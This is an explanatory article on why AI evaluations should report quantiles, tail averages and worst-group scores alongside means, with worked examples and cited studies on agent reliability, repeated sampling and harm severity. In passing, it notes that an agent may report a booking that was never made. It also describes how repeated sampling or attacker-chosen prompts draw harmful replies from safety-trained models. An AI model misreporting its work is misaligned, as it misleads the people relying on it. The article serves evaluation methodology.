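# Reporting quantiles and tails instead of averages in AI evaluations

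## What an average score leaves out

To evaluate an AI system, people give it a set of inputs, score its outputs, and use the scores to judge what it can do or how much harm it might cause. Developers run evaluations while building a model, and companies, governments and outside testers run them before relying on it. The published result is usually an average, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly or the share of its replies that a reviewer judged harmful.

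Very different sets of results can have the same average, and someone deciding whether a system may issue refunds or advise doctors often needs to know about the bad results in particular. Quantiles and tail measures can describe those. Some industries already focus on bad results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which good performance on the average flight would not be enough to meet.

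### From prompts to one number

A prompt is one test input, such as a question, a request, or a whole task like booking a flight through an airline's software. A run is one attempt by the model at one prompt. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so one run on a prompt can be right and another wrong.

A judge then decides whether the run succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes several kinds of judge. Some are code, such as a script that checks whether a repaired program passes its tests. Code is fast and repeatable, but it can mark down a valid answer in an unexpected form. Others are language models that grade against written criteria. They can grade free text but need calibration against people. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. The verdict also depends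 on what the judge checks. If a flight-booking agent reports that the flight is booked, the judge should check the airline's database for a reservation rather than rely on the report.

Publications use different terms for the same parts of an evaluation. Anthropic calls a prompt a task and a run a trial, while *Best Practice* (2026) calls a prompt a test item. That document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

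*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model ran every prompt six times, for a total of 3,264 runs per model. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer and returned yes or no. A prompt's score is the share of its six runs that received a yes, and a model's mean score is the average of its 544 prompt scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest mean score, 97.8%.

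The usual way of evaluating AI systems is older than today's language models. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, found that most areas of AI use the same method, which is to test a system on many instances, score each one, and reduce the scores to a few figures. They acknowledge that a single figure shows performance at a glance and makes systems easy to compare.

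### Means, quantiles and tails

Suppose a model attempts each of ten prompts 20 times. It succeeds every time on six of them, and its success rates on the other four are 95%, 90%, 75% and 40%.

The mean is the ordinary average, the total divided by the count, and here it is 90%. A quantile is a position in the ranked list: the score below which a stated share of the prompts falls. A percentile is a quantile with the share given in hundredths. If one lines the ten prompts up from worst to best, the 50th percentile, also known as the median, lies halfway along and is 100%. The 15th percentile lies near the bottom and is 75%. (With so few prompts the definition can only hold roughly.)

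The tail is the bad end of the list, here the prompts at 75% and 40%. An evaluator can describe it with a low quantile or with the average of the scores in it, which here is 57.5%. The mean of 90% is correct, but a user who mostly sends requests like the worst prompt will see the model fail more often than it succeeds.

### Where the bad results fall

In that example the tail is across prompts, because the model fails some of them far more often than others. Burnell and colleagues give a real case, a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed that it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Burnell and colleagues add that the same system would score much higher if it were retested only on light-skinned faces. So the mean depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model, and whoever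 assembles the test chooses the mix.

Failures can also form a tail among repeated runs of the same prompt. A model with a 75% success rate on a request will fail about one run in four on average, even though the request is identical each time. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which take actions with software tools, and repeated every task five times. They set the randomness to zero where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed when they repeated it, because small differences in how servers process a request are enough to change the output.

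An average score can also leave out severity, the amount of harm a failure does. A success rate counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file equally, as zero. Two customer-service agents might each fail in 100 of 1,000 runs. Each of the first agent's failures costs the company $10, while 99 of the second agent's failures cost nothing and one costs $1,000. Both agents have a 90% success rate and an average failure cost of $1 per run, but the second agent's worst failure costs 100 times as much as the first's.

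*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measured how often AI medical recommendations could cause harm separately from how severe that harm would be. Its benchmark, *NOHARM*, contains 1,100 items built from specialist consultations, and a panel of 29 physicians supplied 12,747 annotations on whether particular medical actions would benefit or harm the patient. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that, across 20 language models and four clinical tools, there was potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The share of omissions should worry anyone designing a judge, because an answer that leaves out an urgent test can be fluent and correct in every sentence, and a judge that marks only what the answer includes will pass it.

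Severity scores can hide rare, serious failures when they are averaged. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for broken rules in each agent's record and rate each breach as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). They then averaged the ratings over the tasks with a breach. Ten low breaches give an average of 0.25, and replacing one of them with a high breach raises it only to 0.325. The researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argued, an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

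### Two models that both score 90%

Two models with the same 90% average success rate can have very different tails. In a hypothetical example, model A succeeds 90% of the time on every prompt, while model B always succeeds on 90% of prompts and never succeeds on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of four successes in a row on a random prompt | 66% | 90% |
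| 5th percentile of per-prompt success | 90% | 0% |

A succeeds on 90% of runs for every prompt, so its probability of four successes in a row on any prompt is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. B always succeeds on 90% of the prompts and always fails on the rest, so its probability of four successes in a row on a randomly drawn prompt is 0.9. Ranking the prompts by success rate gives a 5th percentile of 90% for A and zero for B, because B fails every run on its bottom tenth of prompts.

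B is therefore better on repeated runs, while A is better on its worst prompts, so advice to "report the tail" is incomplete unless it specifies which tail. Either ranking could reverse once severity is counted, because the example doesn't specify whether a failure is a misplaced comma or a wiped database.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from the same research group as the agent study, argues that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allow targeted fixes, whereas failures that move around do not. B fails on a fixed set of tasks, but an operator may not be able to identify that set. Kelly and colleagues wrote their prompts in families of four close variants, and a model's failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78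 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three variants together. An operator who knew that B failed on that variant would have had trouble describing which future requests to keep away from B. If the operator can check each answer and try again after a failure, a second attempt raises A's success rate to 99%, while B gains nothing from any number of attempts.

Real models lie between A and B. For a given mean, the chance of four successes in a row is lowest when every prompt has the same success rate, as in A, and highest when every prompt is all or nothing, as in B. GPT-6.2 Astra had a mean of 97.8% on *Humanity's First Exam*, so its chance of four successes in a row could be anywhere from 91.5% to 97.8%. Kelly and colleagues measured 97.5%, so Astra is close to B. It fails few prompts, and it fails the same ones nearly every time. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the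 18 models, had a mean of 68.7%, which gives a possible range of 22% to 69%. Its measured rate was 52.6%, so it is a mixture of A and B.

The strictest measure requires success on every run of all four variants. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on this measure came from prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and the other half came from prompts with mixed results. The researchers built the test from prompts that at least one model had already failed, so the split could well be different in everyday use.

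Sets of questions can differ in the same way as models A and B. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work at the US standards institute, compares two sets on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One set contains word problems about small tables of data, and the other contains logical arguments to classify as valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question, as with model B. Results on the logic questions were closer to model A's pattern.

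An evaluator who runs each prompt only once cannot tell A from B. On 100 prompts, each model will succeed about 90 times, and the results don't show whether the failures would happen again. Running the failed prompts a second time would distinguish the models, because A would pass about nine in ten of them and B would pass none.

Variance is the standard measure of spread. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a model's scores into the variance between questions plus the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. The total is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both A and B, but all of A's variance comes from repeated answers and all of B's comes from differences between questions. Separating the two parts requires several answers per question.

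Variation between repeated answers is large enough to change published scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs from six agent systems and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even with the randomness setting at zero. Model B, by contrast, would get the same score every time it was tested on the same prompts. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) reports that evaluators of agents that search a collection of documents before answering still commonly run each query once and publish a single score.

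## Which decisions need a mean and which need a tail

Suppose a company wants to know how much the mistakes of an AI refund assistant will cost it over a year. If the losses from separate mistakes simply add up, the company can multiply three numbers:

expected harm = deployment volume × failure rate × average severity

At a deployment volume of a million runs, with a failure rate of 0.5% and an average loss of $20 per failure, the company should expect 5,000 failures and a loss of $100,000. It doesn't need to know how the failures are distributed across prompts or runs to calculate this. Models A and B, which both failed 10% of the time, would have the same expected loss if their failures were equally expensive.

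The failure rate in this formula is a mean, however rare the failures are, because it is the average score when each run is scored 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging the money lost across all runs gives the failure rate times the average severity in one step. So someone who worries about rare disasters often needs the mean of a different score rather than a quantile or a tail average.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same idea to safety failures, multiplying a model's measured failure probability by the expected number of queries. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in expected failures. A success rate of 99.9% leaves 1,000 failures per million runs, while 99.99% leaves 100. The forecast depends on what counts as a failure, so the researchers repeated it with three definitions. The narrowest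 counted only harmful replies, the next added replies that failed to refuse, and the widest also included gibberish. With 9,000 replies from each model, they could measure a failure rate of 1% but would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million runs.

A mean can account for severity by weighting each failure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a limit on weighted failures per 1,000 requests, set according to how risky the use is. A critical failure counts as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. Six low failures therefore use up as much of the limit as one critical failure. This makes sense only if a critical failure does about six times as much harm as a low one, and deleting a customer database does far more than that. Weights proportional to the real losses would fix this while still using a mean.

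### Means are easy to estimate and compare

An overall mean can be recalculated from the group means when the mix of requests changes. If 80% of requests are billing questions with a 1% failure rate and 20% are disputes with a 5% failure rate, the overall rate is 1.8%. If disputes grow to 40% of requests, it rises to 2.6%. Recalculating an overall 5th percentile, however, requires the full list of scores for each type of request.

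Means also have well-understood error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how far a mean score would typically move if the evaluator drew a new sample. For a score s on n questions marked right or wrong, it is √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 92%.

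Miller adds two refinements. The first applies to tests that ask several questions about the same passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. The second is to compare two models question by question. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the noise cancels out.

In Miller's worked example, an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of three percentage points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The example leaves out the randomness between repeated runs. Adding Miller's own figures for that randomness to his formula, with one run per question, raises the number to almost 3,900. Running each question several times lowers the number again. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that comparing models problem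 by problem and averaging repeated answers cuts the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between two and four.

Estimating a low quantile uses less of the data than estimating the mean. All 969 questions contribute to the mean, but only about 48 lie below the 5th percentile, and those largely determine any estimate of the tail.

Published comparisons often fall short of this standard even for means. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed a ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation methods were 40 to 60% too small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual formula works for tests with thousands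 of questions but understates the uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred. NIST showed on data from 22 language models that more elaborate statistical models often measure the uncertainty more precisely. An evaluator who moves from means to tails gives up most of these statistical methods, and should have a reason for doing so.

### When one failure is too many

One reason is that a single failure may be intolerable, for example if an agent could wipe the only copy of a hospital's records. The hospital then wants to know the chance that this ever happens. If a run fails with probability p, it avoids failure with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all N of them avoid failure with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. What remains is the chance of at least one failure:

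chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each. The expected number of harmful outputs is one per day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. The paper approximates this chance as N × p, which gives 1, but that approximation is accurate only when N × p is well below 1. About 37% of days will have no harmful output, another 37% exactly one, and 26% two or more.

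Over a week, the chance of at least one failure rises to 99.9%. To keep that chance to 1% over a year at this volume, the model would need a failure probability of about one in 36 billion.

At any fixed volume, the system with the lower p also has the lower chance of at least one failure, so this formula never reverses a ranking by failure rate, but it does change how low the rate must be. It also requires a separate rate for catastrophic failures, because the hospital can't answer its question with a figure that mixes wiped records with formatting errors. The formula assumes that failures are independent. If a faulty software update causes many failures at once, the average number per day can stay the same while the number of days with any failure falls.

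### When users repeat or choose their prompts

A test that runs each prompt once measures the risk when a user asks once, but someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. If a prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful reply, a user who sends it a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the training. With one reply per request, always taking the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few replies per request, but less safe after about 1,000. Some of the increase may come from the judge, since even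 one that is rarely wrong will make some mistakes across 10,000 replies. The models were also small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading systems.

Which prompt a user chooses can matter more than how many times they repeat it. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. Its mean failure rate is 0.1%, which is an accurate forecast for users who pick prompts at random. But an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can make the model fail every time, and can post the prompt online for others to use. When attackers can choose the prompts, the evaluator needs the failure probability of the most vulnerable ones.

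### When a task has many steps

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and cannot recover from an error, completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete it 95% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.95% per step. *CreditAudit* (2026), which compares models across different styles of prompt, also notes that an agent's rare failures can break a multi-step task. Real agents do better than this calculation suggests when they notice and repair their errors.

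For a long task, a mean over steps is misleading. If each prompt is a whole task, the mean score is the share of tasks that succeed, which already includes the effect of chaining steps. A company that needs the same task done correctly every day still has to know how the system performs over repeated runs, but it doesn't need a tail measure just because the task is long.

### When a few people or a few cases bear the harm

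Suppose an assistant fails 30% of the time for 5% of its users and 1% of the time for everyone else, for an overall failure rate of 2.45%. A second assistant that fails 2.45% of the time for every user has the same expected harm if the failures are equally severe. Many people would still object to the first, and if the 5% are members of a legally protected group, the disparity may also be illegal. In a letter on NIST's draft testing guidance, published by the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), a coalition asks for results broken down by protected class in areas such as housing, lending and healthcare. The coalition also asks NIST to define discriminatory outputs as a form of worst-case behavior that evaluators must assess. Decisions where such disparities matter need a mean for each group, with attention to the worst one.

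Harm can also be concentrated in a few extreme events. The true mean loss includes these events at their full weight. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, the tail summarizes what matters and mean performance doesn't, which goes too far as a claim about expected harm. But an evaluator only has the mean of a sample, which can be far from the true mean. Suppose one run in 100,000 loses $10 million and the rest lose nothing. The true mean loss is $100 per run. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no such event, and the evaluator would then estimate the loss at zero. Otherwise, the estimate would be at least $10,000 per run. Neither estimate is useful for a budget, so the evaluator has to study the extreme events separately.

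### Best runs and worst runs

Tests of dangerous capabilities focus on a model's best runs, while tests of dependability focus on its worst. If a model succeeds on half its runs at some task, then in ten independent runs it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@10) and a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time (pass^10). For breaking into a computer network, pass@10 is the relevant figure, because an attacker can discard nine failed attempts and use the tenth. An employer using the model to process a payroll needs pass^10, because the employer relies on every run.

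The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It adds that an evaluator who wants to find the upper limit of a capability may need to change the prompts between runs so that the model refuses less and understands the task better. Princeton University quotes NIST's draft guidance that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior." These terms can confuse readers because a model's best performance on a dangerous task is the worst case for safety.

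Counting only the best run assumes that the attacker can recognize it. An attacker can check an exploit by running it, but a person without expertise who receives ten sets of laboratory instructions, one of them correct, may have no practical way to tell which one it is. In that case, the success rate on a single run is a better estimate of that person's chance of succeeding.

The most dangerous run is only a lower bound on what the model could do, however many runs the evaluator makes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point about safety assessments generally and adds that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

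Some measures fall between a mean and a tail. METR, an organization that tests how well AI agents can work on their own, estimates the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% figure would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. METR also reports that on tasks near its 50% limit of about two hours and 17 minutes, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could perhaps give the agent the first group of tasks, but the 50% figure doesn't identify them.

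### With and without a human reviewer

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person approves its output before it takes effect. They note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability, with programmers there to catch the mistakes. An agent that works unattended has no one to catch its mistakes. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

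Suppose each success saves a company $10 and each failure that takes effect costs it $490. Without human review, the system breaks even at a success rate of 98%, because 98 successes save $980 and two failures cost $980. At 90%, every 100 runs save $900 and lose $4,900, a net loss of $4,000. If a person checks every output at $2 each and stops all the failures, the company gains $700 on the same 100 runs with the same model. It loses money again if the reviewer misses more than about one failure in seven.

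METR (2026) likewise notes that tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating when reliability is critical and the output is hard to check. The 98% requirement in the calculation comes from an ordinary mean, so unattended use requires a higher mean but doesn't by itself require a tail statistic. Any failure that could cost far more than $490 before somebody notices should be examined separately.

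Review changes which failures matter as well as how many. A reviewer will easily spot gibberish but may miss an omission. The evaluator should therefore measure the failures that remain after review, ideally by having real reviewers check outputs that include known errors.

### Objections to deciding by the tail

Tail statistics can mislead too. A quantile shows where the bad results begin but not how bad they get. Suppose the worst 5% of one system's runs each lose $100, while another system's worst 5% start at $100 and run up to $1 million. Both have the same 95th percentile of loss. *SHARP* (2026), which profiles the social harms of language models, uses a tail average as its main safety comparison because the average of the worst 5% rises when those results get worse.

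A rule based on the worst failure found penalizes careful testing. A developer that does 100,000 runs will usually find a worse failure than one that does 100, even if their systems are identical, so the rule is fair only if all developers test equally thoroughly.

The most serious objection to a tail rule is that it can reject a system that would reduce total harm. Suppose human staff handle a million cases a year, get 2% of them wrong, and lose $500 on each error, for a total of $10 million. An AI system would make the $500 error in only 0.5% of cases, which costs $2.5 million, but twice a year it would also make an error that costs $1 million. The total is $4.5 million, less than half of what the staff lose. A rule against any system capable of a $1 million error would keep the more expensive process in place. The comparison should always include whatever the system would replace, which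 also has a tail, though often nobody has measured it.

A defender of the tail rule can answer that the estimate of two large errors a year is the least certain number in the calculation. If the real figure is 20, the AI system loses $22.5 million, more than twice as much as the staff. A test of 10,000 runs would probably not show which figure is right. It has a 98% chance of showing no large errors if the system makes two a year, and still an 82% chance if it makes 20. The argument for the tail rule is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because savings on other cases can offset a company's loss but not a patient's death.

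The choice between a mean and a tail depends on how well someone can estimate the rate of the worst failures and whether the decision-maker could recover from one. A company that can pay for a $1 million error, and has good evidence about how often it happens, should use expected harm. If the evidence is poor or one failure would be ruinous, it makes sense to set a separate limit on the tail, even if that makes the average worse.

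The table matches common decisions to the statistics they need.

| Decision | Statistic |
| --- | --- |
| Budgeting for many small, recoverable errors | Mean loss per run × deployment volume |
| Choosing between two models for everyday work | Difference in mean score on the same prompts, with error bars |
| Deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough | Rate of that failure alone, converted to the chance of at least one at the deployment volume |
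| Opening a system to people who may try to misuse it | Failure probability of the most vulnerable prompts, over as many runs as a user can make |
| Judging whether a model has a dangerous capability | Best of many runs (pass@k), after efforts to draw the capability out |
| Letting an agent repeat a task unattended | Chance that every run of the whole task succeeds (pass^k), plus the rate of severe failures |
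| Using a model whose output a person checks | Mean score, cost of review and share of failures the reviewer misses |
| Serving groups of users with different needs | Mean for each group, including the worst |
| Comparing systems whose worst failures vary widely in cost | Mean loss and tail average |
| Replacing an existing process | Expected harm and tail average for both the old process and the new one |

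## Choosing a quantile, a tail average or a worst group

Suppose a judge grades a support assistant's answers to 20 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. From worst to best, the scores are:

10, 30, 50, 60, 66, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 85, 86, 88, 90, 91, 93, 95, 96, 97, 99

The total is 1,520, so the mean is 76. An evaluator could truthfully describe the bad end of this list as 30, 20 or 61, depending on the statistic.

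### A quantile and a tail average of 20 scores

The quantile at share p is the lowest score s for which at least a share p of all the scores are s or less. It can be estimated from n scores by sorting them from lowest to highest and taking the one at position p × n, rounded up. The 10th percentile of 20 scores is the second lowest, which is 30 here. Many statistics programs interpolate between neighboring scores instead, and a common default gives 48 for the same list. The gap shrinks with more prompts, but on a small test the evaluator should say which rule the software used.

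The tail average at share p is the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to p:

tail average = (1/p) × ∫₀ᵖ quantile(t) dt

The estimated tail average is the mean of the lowest p × n scores. The worst 10% of the 20 scores in the list are 10 and 30, so their tail average is 20. For the worst 20% it is 37.5, and for the worst 100% it is the mean of the whole list. If p × n isn't a whole number, the next score is weighted by the leftover fraction. For example, the worst 12% of 20 prompts is 2.4 prompts, so the tail average is (10 + 30 + 0.4 × 50) / 2.4 = 25.

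If the lowest score fell from 10 to 0, the 10th percentile would still be 30, but the tail average would drop from 20 to 15. This sensitivity makes the tail average a noisier estimate than a mean. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether pairs of models were practically equal in toxicity, and allowed a margin twice as wide for the average of the worst tenth as for the mean.

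An evaluator also has to decide whether to rank prompts or repeated runs of the same prompt. *SHARP* averages over the worst 5% of prompts, with one response to each. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that averages over the worst responses to the same prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a tail by the model, the metric and the distribution of prompts, so a 5th percentile on deliberately hard prompts is not comparable with one on everyday requests.

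### Why pass/fail results are not enough

When every score is 1 or 0, every quantile is also 1 or 0. A model that fails 4% of its runs has a 5th percentile of 1, while one that fails 6% has a 5th percentile of 0. The 5th percentile shows only whether the failure rate has reached 5%, so the failure rate itself is more informative.

A tail average of pass/fail scores is hardly better. If the failure rate f is below p, the worst share p of runs contains every failure and some successes, and the tail average is 1 − f/p, which is the mean on a different scale. For the worst 10% of runs, a failure rate of 4% gives 0.6 and one of 2% gives 0.8. Once f reaches p, the tail average is zero however much worse the model gets.

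*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that the same thing happens with graded scores if few runs fall short of the top grade. If 97% of answers get five out of five, the worst 10% includes every imperfect answer, so its average rises and falls exactly with the mean.

A common definition of the tail average, the mean of all scores at or below the quantile, also fails when scores are tied. It works for continuous scores, but with pass/fail results and 4% failures, the 10th percentile is 1, every score is at or below 1, and the "tail average" is the overall mean of 96%. The formula with the integral gives the correct 60%.

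The remedy is to grade how good or bad each answer is, or to run each prompt repeatedly and use its success rate as the score. The second approach needs many runs. Model A succeeds 90% of the time on every prompt, so its true 5th percentile is 90%. With five runs per prompt, about 8% of its prompts would have three or fewer successes by chance, and the evaluator would report a 5th percentile of 60%. With 100 runs per prompt, the reported figure would be about 85%, which is still too low.

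### Why finance moved to tail averages

Banks have long summarized risk with a quantile of their losses, which they call value at risk. When risks are combined, the total value at risk can be larger than the sum of the separate ones. For example, suppose a company has two AI agents, each with an independent 4% chance per day of making a mistake that costs $100. The 95th percentile of each agent's daily loss is zero, because it loses nothing on 96% of days. But the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of the combined loss is $100. If each agent belonged to a different department, both departments could report zero even though the company's value at risk was $100.

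The tail average doesn't have this problem. Over the worst 5% of days, each agent loses $80 on average, and the two together lose about $103, which is less than the sum of $160. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath argued that under any sensible measure, the measured risk of two combined portfolios should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk lacks this property, and a trader judged by it has no reason to limit losses beyond the quantile.

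There was a practical obstacle, because a tail average seems to require finding the quantile first and then averaging below it, which is awkward when the goal is to improve the result. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) showed how to do both at once. For scores where higher is better, their formula becomes:

tail average = the largest value, over all c, of c − (average shortfall below c) / p

For the list of 20 scores with p = 10% and c = 30, only the score of 10 falls below c. It does so by 20 points, so the average shortfall over all 20 prompts is 1 and the expression equals 30 − 1/0.1 = 20. Any c from 30 to 50 gives the same result, and every other c gives less. Standard optimization methods can optimize this expression directly, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* uses it to train language models. International banking regulators replaced value at risk with a tail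 average in their capital rules for trading losses.

Quantiles are still useful for AI evaluations. If a contract promises that 95% of requests will score at least 60, the parties need to check the 5th percentile.

### The worst group

Suppose five of the 20 prompts were in Spanish and scored 10, 50, 70, 85 and 90. Their mean is 61, while the 15 English prompts average 81. The worst-group score is the lowest of the group means, here 61. It is the score a Spanish-speaking customer should expect on average, and a company can act on it by improving the assistant's Spanish. It can't replace the tail average, because one of the two worst answers, which scored 30, was in English.

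The minimum of several estimates tends to be too low. If a model's true success rate is 80% in each of ten groups, and the evaluator tests 50 prompts per group, the lowest of the ten results will be about 71% on average. With two groups it would be about 77%. So a model tested on more groups will usually look worse, and an evaluator comparing worst-group scores should use the same groups, and the same number of prompts in each, for every model.

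Sometimes nobody knows what the relevant groups are. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, find them automatically by clustering questions to which a model assigns similar predictions. They then compute a measure called HARMONY, which is meant to indicate whether the overall score represents the clusters fairly. Each cluster gets a weight equal to its share of the questions times a factor that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the overall mean:

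weight = share of questions × exp(−((cluster accuracy − mean) / b)²)

The bandwidth b is based on the typical distance of cluster accuracies from their median, with a minimum of two percentage points. Once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, HARMONY is their entropy, −Σ weight × log(weight), divided by the logarithm of the number of clusters. It is 1 when the weights are equal and close to 0 when one cluster has nearly all the weight. Four equally large clusters with accuracies of 95%, 90%, 85% and 50% have a HARMONY of about 0.43.

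Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied this to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, then removed questions from overrepresented clusters. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, stayed fairly stable, while scores on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, often shifted significantly. But they removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, so heavier pruning could account for part of the larger shift.

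HARMONY can also be high despite large gaps between clusters. Two equally large clusters with accuracies of 100% and 60% are equally far from the mean of 80%, so they get equal weights and HARMONY is a perfect 1. Because b usually grows with the differences between clusters, HARMONY can stay the same even if every gap becomes ten times larger. HARMONY may help someone choose a benchmark, but a hospital choosing a model would learn more from the accuracy of the worst cluster.

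### When one model is better at every quantile

All these statistics require a choice, such as the worst 5% or the worst 10%. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by comparing two models across the whole range of scores. A model has first-order dominance over another if its score is at least as high at every quantile, so anyone who prefers higher scores should choose it. Second-order dominance requires only that its tail average be at least as high for every share p of the worst scores, up to the full mean. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, explain that risk-averse people, who value a ten-point gain more at the bottom of the scale than at the top, should prefer such a model.

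Neither model A (90% on every prompt) nor model B (all or nothing) has first-order dominance, because A is better at the 5th percentile and B is better at the 50th. But A has second-order dominance, because its tail average is 90% for every p, while B's starts at zero and reaches 90% only when p covers all the prompts. That is consistent with B's advantage in tasks that need four successes in a row. Someone with such a task gains more from raising a prompt's success rate from 90% to 100% than from zero to 10%, which is the opposite of risk aversion.

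Real pairs of models often satisfy neither condition exactly, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how badly a pair violates dominance. They square the gap between the two curves at every point, add up the squares, and find the share that comes from places where the supposedly better model is behind. Suppose we are testing first-order dominance of A over B, and B is ahead by 0.1 on 90% of the range while A is ahead by 0.9 on the remaining 10%. The violation is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.081), or 10%. To rank many models, they average each model's violations against all the others.

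They also warn against the popular shortcut of subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. This penalizes unusually good results as much as unusually bad ones. A model that always scores 50 gets 50 − 0 = 50. One that scores 50 on nine prompts out of ten and 100 on the tenth has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15, so it gets 40, even though it never does worse than the first model.

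### How often the ranking changes

Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 language models on about 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics that they combined into one score per answer. Flan-T5 came fifth or sixth by mean win rate, a leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others, but last by second-order dominance. It came 11th when the researchers used ChatGPT's judgments instead of the automatic metrics. Open Assistant came first by every method.

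This is good evidence against win rates, but weaker evidence against means. A win rate ignores the size of each win and loss, so a model can rank well by winning narrowly and losing badly. An ordinary mean counts the size of those losses, so it might also have moved Flan-T5 down the ranking. The comparison doesn't include a ranking by the ordinary mean of the combined score, which would have shown whether it did.

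*SHARP* does allow that comparison. It scores the risk of 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with higher scores for more harm, and lists each model's mean and the average of its worst 5%. Both measures rank the models in the same order, except that two neighbors, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, swap places. Their means are 0.46 and 0.45, and their tail averages are 3.50 and 3.78. The paper's summary describes more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar averages, but in the main results, models with similar means have fairly similar tails.

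The proposed use for the tail average is to exclude any model whose tail average is above a set limit. A limit of 4 would admit five of the 11 models, and a limit of 0.6 on the mean would admit the same five. Using the tail average would not have changed the decision here, although evaluators would have had to compute it to know that.

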